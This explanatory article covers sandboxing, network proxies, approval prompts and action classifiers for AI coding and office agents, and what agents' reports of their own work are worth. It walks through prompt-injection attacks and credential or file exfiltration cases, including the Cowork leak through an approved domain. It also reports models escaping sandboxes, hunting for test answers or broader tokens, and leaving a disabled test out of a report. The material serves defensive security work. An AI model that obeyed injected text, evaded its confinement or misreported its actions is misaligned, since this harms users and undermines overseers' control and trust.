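# How tightly to confine AI agents, and what their reports of their own actions are worth

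## What an agent can do, and who sees what it did

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. An agent that can run commands, reach the network and use credentials (passwords and access tokens) gets more done than one that cannot, but it can also do more damage. People who deploy agents therefore confine them to some degree. They give the agent fewer tools, issue it credentials that grant limited access, or run it in a sandbox, which is enforced outside the model and restricts the files, network addresses and processes the agent can reach. They also need to find out what the agent did, and they rely partly on the report it usually writes at the end of a job. Engineers and researchers disagree about how tightly to confine agents and how far to trust their reports.

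### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, turns that text into action. Software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model answers with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a command in a certain folder. If it makes a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends it back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, and then control returns to the user.

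A single request can set off hundreds of calls. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version and continues.

The model can act only through the harness, so an operator can refuse or log its calls there or in a layer beneath it. The loop also puts tool output in the same prompt as the user's instructions, and attackers exploit this.

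### An upgrade, and the access it needs

Suppose a developer asks an agent to upgrade glob, a library that finds files by name pattern, from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3 in a company's code repository, run the tests, and open a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can read line by line and must approve before it enters the code. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) takes this upgrade from the history of an open-source project. Version 10 renames glob's main function, so changing only the version number breaks any code that uses the old name.

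In the loop, the job goes roughly like this. The model requests the file that lists the project's libraries, then has the harness change the version number, install the new release and run the tests. The tests fail. The model reads the error, requests edits to the lines that use the old name, and runs the tests again. When the tests pass, it pushes the change to a new branch of the repository, opens the pull request and writes a closing message.

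Agents often fail at this kind of work. Luo and colleagues ran ten combinations of model and harness on 203 real upgrades and graded the results with tests the agents had not seen. The best combination, Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, completed 100 upgrades (49.3%). Agents frequently repaired some of the affected files but missed others.

Even this routine task requires a good deal of access:

| Access | Why the upgrade needs it | What it could damage |
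|---|---|---|
| Files in the repository | The agent edits the version number and the code | It could delete work, introduce faults or weaken the tests |
| A command line | The agent installs the library and runs the tests | Commands can run with the developer's own rights, so they could erase files elsewhere on the machine or read private keys |
| Package downloads | The new release comes from a public registry | Installing a package can run code that strangers wrote, and an open connection can carry company data out |
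| Repository credentials | The agent pushes a branch and opens the pull request | A token with broad rights could overwrite colleagues' work or open other repositories |

An agent's use of the command line is hard to restrict. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, gives the example of a rule forbidding an agent's file-reading tool from opening the user's private keys. The rule blocks that tool, but an ordinary shell command can still print the same file. The operator can't simply cut off the network either, because package installation then fails. Codex starts with network access off in its usual sandbox setting, and the slides tell students to turn it on for this reason.

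Security engineers use the term blast radius for the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, treats risk as a combination of the blast radius and the likelihood of a failure. Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, reports that training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood while the blast radius has grown. It says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was routine by the time of the post. These are a vendor's statements about its own products. Outsiders often have even less information. Willison (2026), a software developer who praised the post, complained that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, so it is hard to know how far to trust them.

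### Three sources of risk

Anthropic divides the dangers by where they start: with the user, with the model or with an outside attacker.

A user may be malicious or careless. Anthropic's examples include asking an agent to bypass a check the user finds annoying, and running a destructive command the user doesn't understand. In the glob upgrade, a developer in a hurry might tell the agent to get the tests passing by any means, and the agent might delete the ones that fail.

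A model may also take a harmful action that nobody asked for. Some of these actions begin as misunderstandings. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says that less human oversight leaves more room for an agent to misread its user's intent. Others come from persistence. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. The company does not assume that better models will reduce this risk. Weaker models make more obvious errors, while stronger ones make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. For example, an agent whose push fails because it lacks permission might search the developer's machine for a token with broader permissions.

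An outside attacker can attack the agent's software by conventional means or use prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from its user's task. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel-booking agent that consults a compromised flight-search tool. The search results include an instruction to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker, which an undefended agent may follow. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a long-standing weakness of conventional computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory, so one can pass for the other. A language model similarly takes in instructions and information as a single body of text.

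Agents need some of the instructions that arrive from outside, so removing them all would not solve the problem. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a tool's documentation is supposed to change an agent's behaviour. Users also give incomplete instructions and expect the agent to fill the gaps from what it finds. In the upgrade, the agent should follow the instruction in glob's migration notes to replace one import with another. A tampered README in the same package might contain an instruction to send a settings file to an outside address. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such instructions by where they came from and how far they change the task, and find that current agents have no dependable way to establish where an instruction came from.

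Refusing to read outside material would also have drawbacks. Luo and colleagues wrote a short guide that told agents to consult migration documentation, update affected code throughout the repository and test their changes. With the guide, pass rates for the two best combinations rose by a relative 15.0% and 6.1%, though the experiment does not isolate the documentation's contribution.

Training reduces the danger but does not remove it. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in about 5–6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts.

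The categories can overlap. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. The attacker posed as a colleague, but the instruction reached Claude from its legitimate user, so a defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect.

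### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege limits the damage from all of these sources without requiring anyone to predict which will cause trouble. It is one of eight design principles for protecting shared computers that Saltzer and Schroeder proposed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and it requires every program and user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued mainly that the rule limits the harm an accident or error can cause and leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody suspects misuse. They likened it to the military practice of need-to-know. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reprints the passage in slides for a university course on computer security.

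Under the rule, an agent doing the glob upgrade could write to one repository and download from one package registry. Its token would let it push a new branch and open a pull request, but not merge. It would have no access to private keys or other repositories.

Deciding this in advance is harder for an agent than for an ordinary program. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can compare that list with the code. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has only a task in plain language, and the task can change. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a code-hosting service. Least privilege there means access to that issue and its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, and by then the agent may already have read untrusted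 text. The tests in the upgrade might also turn out to need a database that the developer forgot to mention. Unless the operator has already granted more access than the task seemed to need, the work stops until someone grants it.

Zhang and colleagues propose creating a new agent for each task, giving it only the data the task requires, and discarding it when the task ends. An injected instruction should then last only as long as the agent that read it. The system still has to determine what each task requires.

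### Record, report and artefact

An agent's work can leave behind a record of its actions, the agent's own report of what it did, and an artefact that people can review. These have different authors and leave out different things, but people easily treat one as a substitute for another.

The action record is a log that the surrounding system writes and the agent cannot alter. A good record of the upgrade would include every command with its arguments, output and time, from the first file the agent opened to the final push. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends linking each tool call to the request that started it, the permissions in force and the data it touched. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to also record the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected, and to build an interface where users can inspect what the agent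 did for them.

Existing logs often contain too little to reconstruct what an agent did. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between whether a log records an action and whether anyone could reconstruct the action from it. For example, an entry may show that an agent called a database but omit both the query and the reply. The action counts as recorded, but an investigator still can't tell what the agent asked for or what it received.

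What a log can prove also depends on who writes it. Zhao (2026) observes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that agents often record their own approvals, and that signatures can protect a log's entries but don't show that every event has an entry. Zhao suggests comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent does not write, kept at a point every relevant action must pass through. This could be the mail gateway's log for outgoing email, or the repository host's list of pushes for the upgrade.

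Even a complete record may not look suspicious. Anthropic warns that once a poisoned document has steered an agent into sending data out, the log contains only "a successful, authorized API call". Saltzer and Schroeder had already considered whether reliable evidence of a breach could replace a mechanism that prevents one. For example, a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet forces a thief to leave visible damage. They noted that computer systems rarely relied on such evidence, because a clever attacker could repair the damage and erase the traces.

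The self-report is the agent's own account of what it did. Bolin explains that every turn in Codex ends with a message to the user, and his example is one sentence saying that the agent has added the file the user wanted. The model generates this message, like all its output, from its prompt, which after a long job may contain a condensed history instead of the original calls. The basic loop has no step that compares the message with the log.

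For the upgrade, the agent might report that glob is now at version 10.3.3 and that all tests pass, but leave out that it disabled a failing test or opened a credentials file while looking for a token. Its report can also include information that a list of commands lacks. For example, the agent might explain that it skipped some tests because it had no database, and that it is unsure whether the new version treats hidden files the same way.

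The reviewable artefact is a finished piece of work that a person can inspect before it takes effect. Here it is the pull request, which shows each new line beside the one it replaces. A reviewer can find the disabled test there even if the agent did not mention it. But the pull request does not show actions that left the repository's files unchanged. If the README led the agent to send credentials to a stranger, the pull request could still show a flawless upgrade.

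Missing work is also hard to see in a pull request, because a file that the agent should have changed but didn't is absent from the list of changes. Tests catch some of these omissions. Luo and colleagues cite a September 2026 report by the music service Spotify about an automated library upgrade that passed the existing safety checks but failed after deployment and affected users.

### Four views

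Advocates of a tight sandbox want to limit what an agent can reach, so that the worst outcome is tolerable however the agent behaves. Advocates of checking want a person or a separate model to allow or refuse an action before it runs. Advocates of reporting would give the agent more freedom and rely on it to disclose what it did, including its failures and any instructions it broke. Advocates of review would let the agent prepare work freely but let that work take effect only through something a person can inspect.

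Most deployments combine these approaches. Codex has one setting for the agent's boundary and another for when the agent must ask for approval. It ends each turn with a message, and a coding job often ends in a pull request too. Claude Code originally asked for approval before writing files, running commands or using the network. Anthropic added a sandbox after users began paying less attention to the requests.

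The mixture also depends on the user's habits. The UT Austin instructor's own agent can run any command without asking, except those matching about twenty blocked patterns that cover the classic disasters. Instead of approving commands, the instructor keeps everything important committed and pushed to a remote copy, and reads the changes afterwards. The slides advise students not to start with these settings.

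## The case for a tight sandbox

Training, system prompts and classifiers make harmful actions less likely, but a boundary in the operating system can make some of them impossible because it applies however the model behaves. Anthropic therefore advises developers to contain an agent's environment before trying to steer the model. Even a low success rate for prompt injection matters, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

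The boundary also applies whether the risk comes from a user, the model or an attacker. If the credentials for a cloud account never enter the sandbox, the agent can't send them out at a careless user's request, use them to get around an obstacle, or expose them to an attacker who has hijacked it.

The other half of the argument is that a tight sandbox lets an agent work faster, with fewer interruptions. An agent with unrestricted access to a machine has to stop for approval whenever it might do damage, and people who answer many such requests stop reading them. If the sandbox keeps the worst possible damage tolerable, the harness can run the agent's commands without asking. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can work unattended inside it.

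The harness could enforce the limits itself by inspecting each command before running it. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks systems to test them, argues that this isn't enough. Once a command starts another program, the harness can no longer see or control that program. In the glob upgrade, the harness handles a request to install a package, but the installer may then run scripts from the package, and those may start further programs. Attackers use this gap to reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one. Limits in the operating system cover every program in the chain.

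### Limits on files and processes

A program has to request each file or network connection it opens from the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can refuse. When the model in Claude Code requests a shell command, the harness can start that command under restrictions that also apply to every process the command starts. On macOS the harness uses Seatbelt, which is built into the system, and on Linux it uses a tool called bubblewrap.

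According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can by default write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds. It can read almost everything on the machine, including files that hold credentials, unless the user protects them. Codex has a similar default because, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, compilers and build tools depend on files outside the project, and confining reads to the project would break many ordinary jobs.

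Some files inside the project folder also need protection. Claude Code loads settings from there, along with hooks, which are commands it runs automatically at certain moments. A command that could edit these files could grant itself permissions or plant code that later runs outside the sandbox. So the sandbox blocks writes to them, and a user can allow those writes only by turning off file isolation entirely. Codex keeps its own settings folder and the repository's internal folder read-only for the same reason.

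A confined process might also get an unconfined program to act for it. The macOS sandbox blocks Apple Events, the messages one application uses to control another. On Linux, the comparable risk comes from Unix sockets, which are local connections between programs. Anthropic warns that a command with access to the socket for Docker, a widely used container manager, effectively has access to the host machine.

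### The proxy and its allowlist

Because jobs like the glob upgrade need downloads, operators usually allow some network access through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic to approved destinations. The list of those destinations is the allowlist. In Claude Code, the download goes through these steps:

1. The installer tries to reach the package registry. On Linux it runs in a network namespace, a private set of network connections with no link to the outside. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to the proxy. The installer can therefore get out only through the proxy.
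2. The proxy compares the registry's hostname with the allowlist, which starts empty.
3. If the hostname is missing, the next step depends on the settings. Usually the command waits while the user or a separate model decides. Under a strict setting, the proxy refuses.
4. The proxy looks up the address behind an approved hostname. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, where private services may be listening.
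5. The proxy opens the connection and relays the download.

Programs that ignore the proxy can't connect, even to approved hosts. Most database drivers ignore it, so a developer whose tests need a database may have to run those tests outside the sandbox.

By default, the proxy relies on the hostname that the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, so a program can sometimes disguise its real destination by giving an approved one. Anthropic suggests that operators who need a stronger guarantee install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

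### Why each limit needs the other

*Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of Claude Code's sandbox, argues that a sandbox must limit access to both files and the network. An agent with open network access could read a developer's private keys and send them out. If only the network were restricted, the agent could alter a program or start-up script that runs outside the sandbox. An altered start-up script would then run with the developer's own network access the next time the developer opened a terminal.

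Loosening either the file limits or the network limits can therefore undo the other. Anthropic tells users who make more folders writable to check that they haven't opened a route to the network, and users who allow more network access to check that they haven't opened a route to the files.

Even sensible settings for both leave a gap, because the agent must be able to change the project it is working on. OpenAI describes an agent that tampers with a code formatter installed inside the project folder. The change might not appear in the list of modified files, since version control often ignores installed packages. If the developer's editor runs the formatter on every save, the tampered copy runs outside the sandbox at the next save. OpenAI relies on training to cover the remaining risk.

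### Keeping credentials outside

An agent that pushes code or calls a paid service needs a credential, and the simplest method is to put it in the agent's environment. NVIDIA's red team, which spent six months attacking AI agents, argues against this in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*. Network limits kept the testers from sending secrets out directly, but the testers could still often get credentials through the chat window by leading the agent to reveal what it could read. File and network limits can't prevent this once the agent can read the secret.

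The alternative is to have the proxy hold the credential, as Anthropic's developer guide *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends. The agent sends a request without the secret, and the proxy adds the secret before forwarding it. Many programs won't start without a credential, so some products supply a placeholder. Claude Code can give a command a meaningless token and have the proxy substitute the real one, but only on requests to hosts the user has chosen. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this. The feature is optional, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect.

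The cloud version of Claude Code applies the idea to repositories. The agent holds a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent pushes the glob upgrade, the proxy checks details such as whether the push goes to the permitted branch. It then attaches the real token and forwards the push to the code host.

This prevents theft of the credential, but an agent can still misuse the access it grants. If the token permits deleting branches and the proxy doesn't check for deletions, the agent can delete branches without seeing the token.

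### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's May 2026 account compares three products. Claude.ai is a chat service that can also write and run code. Claude Code works in a developer's own files, and Claude Cowork does general office work on a user's desktop computer. Anthropic gave each a different boundary, partly according to how well its users could judge what an agent was about to do.

| Product and design | Blast radius | Overhead | What the user must understand |
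|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai: a temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The container | Starting a container | Nothing about commands |
| Claude Code: a sandbox on the developer's machine | The local project folder | Low, because the operating system applies the limits directly | Shell commands, in order to judge requests for approval |
| Claude Cowork: a virtual machine on the user's desktop | The folders the user shares | Booting a full virtual machine | Nothing about commands, but the user chooses what to share |

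The claude.ai container has its own file system, which lasts for one session and contains none of the user's local files. It runs under gVisor, software that intercepts a program's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself. A bad command can't affect the user's computer, so Anthropic's main concern is to protect its own servers and isolate customers from each other. The drawbacks are that the agent has no lasting workspace and that gVisor slows some jobs. Anthropic estimates in its deployment guide that pure computation slows very little, but that work that opens and closes many files can be 10 to 200 times slower.

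Claude Code needs the developer's files and tools, so running it in a remote container would remove much of its value. Anthropic at first relied on approval prompts because it reasoned that developers can read shell commands and already install untrusted packages several times a week. Within weeks, developers were paying less attention to the prompts, and this approval fatigue led the company to add the sandbox.

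Anthropic's October 2025 announcement reports that the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84% in internal usage, but gives no sample size. Anthropic's own staff are unlikely to be typical users. The figure also doesn't show whether the sandbox reduced harm. A developer who used to see 100 prompts would now see 16 and might read those more carefully, but Anthropic did not measure whether anyone does.

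The sandbox in Claude Code is also looser than its name suggests. It is off by default and covers only shell commands, so the agent's file-editing tools, its hooks and any local MCP servers (programs that connect an agent to other tools and data) run outside it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, usually after the user or a separate model approves. In a guide to its isolation options, Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone is not sufficient for unattended work and recommends a boundary around the whole Claude Code process for sessions that skip approval.

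Users can also believe they have a sandbox when they don't. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. GitLab, which uses Anthropic's open-source sandbox software for its own agents, says that their runs can likewise succeed with no protection and only a warning in the log. It has since added a setting that makes such runs fail.

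Cowork's users are office workers, and Anthropic did not expect them to judge shell commands. It therefore confined the agent to a virtual machine, a boundary that doesn't depend on users' approval. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer, with its own kernel and files. Cowork's contains the folder the user selects and little else from the desktop. Users can share a folder as read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them. Credentials stay in the desktop's password store.

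The first version of Cowork ran the entire agent inside the virtual machine, so no outside component had the authority to grant an exception. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working completely. Anthropic moved the agent loop out and kept code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the fault. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the code that Claude runs. Local MCP servers also moved outside, where they run like any other program the user installs.

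A virtual machine has the most overhead of the three, though the NVIDIA red team considers it often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. A virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from a company's security software.

### A prompt pasted by an employee

In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs after its user pasted in a prompt from an attacker's email. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

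The company concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, since an approval prompt would have gone to the person the attacker had just deceived. Restricting file access could have kept the credentials out of reach, and restricting network access could have blocked the upload regardless of who asked for it.

However, the boundary would have to be tighter than Claude Code's current defaults, which let a sandboxed command read credential files and usually leave the user to decide whether to allow an unfamiliar destination. An employee who trusted the email might well have approved it. A strict allowlist takes that decision away from the user.

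Anthropic does not report repeating the exercise with these limits in place, so its conclusion is based on how the limits work, not on a test. The 25 runs measured how reliably one prompt worked after somebody had pasted it, not how often employees would fall for such an email. "Only" may also be too strong, because a separate model that refused to send credentials anywhere, whoever asked, might have stopped the upload, though it could also have missed it.

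The prompt could also have entered the company through Slack, the office messaging service. Staff had shared it there to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### A leak through an approved destination

A network limit stops uploads to unknown servers but may not stop uploads to servers the operator has approved. The news site The Decoder reported that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this against Cowork in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of the product.

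Cowork limits outgoing traffic to protect users against theft of their files through hidden instructions, as Willison pointed out in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026). In this attack, a file in the user's shared folder contained such instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account through Anthropic's file service. The proxy checked the destination and let the files through because the allowlist included Anthropic's address, which Cowork needs in order to work.

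The proxy had followed its rule correctly, but the rule was too coarse, because a hostname doesn't identify what a program does at a service or whose account it uses. Cowork reached the model at an address that also stored files for every other customer, so allowing the agent to contact it also allowed uploads to any of their accounts. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function available at that address.

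Most agents need destinations with this property. The glob upgrade, for example, requires access to the code host, which holds strangers' repositories as well as the company's. Anthropic's documentation warns that allowing a domain as broad as GitHub's can make it possible to send stolen data out. GitLab adds that an agent that takes over an approved service also gains that service's connections, so an allowlist can let an agent reach well beyond the destinations it names.

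Anthropic fixed this by checking the account as well as the destination. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that Cowork session, rejecting any other key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's server fetch material from another address. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other program.

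This closes the route through Anthropic's own service, where the company issues the tokens and knows which one to expect. An operator who approves ten other services would need a similar rule for each, or would have to accept that the agent can use everything those services offer.

According to The Decoder, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already found and disclosed the flaw in Claude's chat service, but Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) traces it to Claude Code in October 2025. Both outlets report PromptArmor's statement that Anthropic had acknowledged the problem without fixing it. Also in October 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Code's sandbox and claimed that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", but its current documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary".

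Anthropic also concludes that software that has survived years of attack deserves more trust than custom software. Hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines), gVisor and the kernel's own filters had that record and held up in its products, but the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed. Yet Anthropic responded to the failure with more custom software, which finer rules generally require.

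Strands Box, a sandbox that Amazon's cloud division AWS released in October 2026, involves the same trade-off. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) explains that ordinary isolation cannot control how an agent uses a tool once the tool is inside the boundary. Strands Box therefore records the agent's actions and applies rules to that record. An operator can block outgoing web requests after the agent has read customer data, or allow a push to the repository only after the tests pass. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that the design requires trusting more code, and that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the rules.

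### NVIDIA's stricter list

The NVIDIA red team divides its January 2026 guidance into mandatory and recommended controls. Anthropic's products meet many of the mandatory controls but depart from several of the recommended ones.

| Control | NVIDIA | Anthropic's products |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing connections | Mandatory: block all but known-good destinations | Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty allowlist and usually asks about new hosts; Cowork uses an allowlist |
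| Writes outside the project | Mandatory: block them in the operating system | Claude Code's sandbox blocks them unless the user adds a folder; Cowork exposes only shared folders |
| Writes to agent settings and extensions | Mandatory: block them, with no option to approve | Claude Code's sandbox blocks shell commands from writing to them; its file-editing tools follow separate permission rules |
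| Reads outside the project | Recommended: block all but necessary files | Claude Code's sandbox allows most reads by default; Cowork exposes only shared folders |
| Parts of the agent inside the sandbox | Recommended: all of them, including hooks and local MCP servers | Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands; Cowork keeps the agent loop and local MCP servers outside |
| Separation from the host's kernel | Recommended: a virtual machine where possible | Claude Code's sandbox shares the kernel; claude.ai uses gVisor and Cowork a virtual machine |
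| Repeated approvals | Recommended: ask every time | Claude Code can remember an approved host for a session or permanently |
| Credentials | Recommended: supply only what the task needs, preferably through a broker | Optional masking in Claude Code; Cowork keeps them in the desktop's password store |

NVIDIA insists on protecting settings files because an attacker who changes them through one successful injection can gain lasting control. A malicious hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three similar flaws in how Claude Code started up. In the simplest case, a hook in a downloaded repository ran before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic now loads such settings only after the user agrees.

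The two companies disagree most clearly about remembered approvals. NVIDIA argues that a hijacked agent can abuse an approval that was legitimate when given. If a developer lets the agent edit a start-up script for a good reason, the agent could later use the same permission to plant code there. Asking every time prevents that reuse, but it brings back some of the interruptions the sandbox was supposed to remove. NVIDIA expects such requests to be rare, because the agent can already read and write freely within its project and use any exceptions the operator listed in advance.

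NVIDIA's evidence comes from its own testers, who don't say how many agents they attacked or how often each control worked. NVIDIA also recommends its own sandbox, OpenShell, among others. The testers do report that network limits made their attacks slower and less reliable. Without a direct connection to the machine, they had to work through the agent itself, restarting sessions when it began to refuse and getting around filters on its output.

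## The case for checking each action instead

A sandbox enforces limits set before the job began, and it allows any action within those limits, whether or not the user wanted it. Advocates of checking each action would instead keep the agent's access broad and stop only the actions that look harmful.

They also object to the upkeep a sandbox needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post, describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and work that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. If each action is checked instead, an agent that finds its tests need a database can try to use it immediately, and the reviewer judges what the agent does there.

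### Approval by a person

A person who reads an approval prompt knows what the job is for and can refuse a command that a fixed rule would have let through. But users of Claude Code rarely refuse. Anthropic's engineering post put the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put it at 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. Most commands are harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. The model OpenAI uses for the same job approves about 99% of requests.

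Cases in which something went wrong are more informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports of file damage by agents partly to failures of user review. In 80 of the 105, the agent's actions went through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide. For example, a prompt to run a project's set-up script shows one short, familiar command but none of the code inside the script, so reading the prompt more carefully would not help. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research on permission prompts that similarly found that people don't necessarily understand the requests they see and pay less attention to warnings that repeat.

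Many users also loosen the rules so that fewer prompts appear. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written their own rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It also found that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same permission. It is unclear from the announcement whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. For these users, an automated reviewer would often add a check where there was none.

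Some people let the agent run and step in when it goes off course, instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This requires them to watch the agent and understand what they see, which gets harder as its commands grow more complex or when several agents run at once.

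*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, concludes that every remedy for approval fatigue then in production either widened what the user trusted or depended on a correctly configured sandbox. It identifies screening by risk as the only approach that promised both few interruptions and high security, but describes it as still academic. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had released reviewers meant to do roughly this.

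### How auto mode works

Anthropic calls its action reviewer auto mode. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions that run without a person present still started with manual permissions.

Each action the agent requests goes through up to three tiers, which Anthropic describes as follows:

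1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, run without review. So do actions that match the user's own narrow permission rules. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as one allowing any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, on the grounds that people can inspect them later through version control.
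3. A separate model, the classifier, examines everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. The filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of benign actions in Anthropic's test. The second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through.

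The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the classifier into approving a bad action. It also removes tool outputs, where an attacker's instructions would usually arrive. If a README tells the agent to send a settings file to an outside address, the classifier never reads the README, but it sees the attempted upload and can compare it with what the user asked for. A separate scanner checks tool outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they appear to contain an attack.

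If the agent cancels a job the user never named, a classifier that can't see tool outputs can't determine whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation because removing the outputs makes the classifier harder to mislead with injected instructions. In its tests, the classifier also did worse on a set of overeager actions (where an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised) when it was given the agent's messages and the tool outputs.

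The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, covering irreversible destruction, sending data out, weakening security, using credentials the agent happened to find, and bypassing review. By default it trusts only the repository the agent is working in, but users can add other services. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion.

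In the glob upgrade, the agent could edit the version number and the code without review. The default exceptions allow it to install packages the project already lists and to push to its own working branch. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), the classifier would block the agent if it then tried to merge its unapproved pull request or approve the request itself. But the classifier does not check edits made inside the project with the editing tool, so it would not stop the agent from disabling a failing test that way.

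After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops the process. A mistaken block therefore does little harm, since the agent can usually find another way to continue. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and the user chose what to do next.

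### People compared with the reviewer

Anthropic's main evidence for making auto mode the default is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but did not know which behaviour it measured.

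The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's share did not change with session length.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the conditions favoured auto mode. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose and had a reason to finish the job. A developer whose production database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. The decline after 50 prompts fits approval fatigue, but the testers who had already answered 50 prompts when the command appeared may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

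Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed to the 11% it missed. A persistent agent can also try more than once. If auto mode had an 89% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts were independent, at least one of three would get through about 30% of the time before the fallback to a person. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, so the 30% figure only illustrates how a small miss rate can add up.

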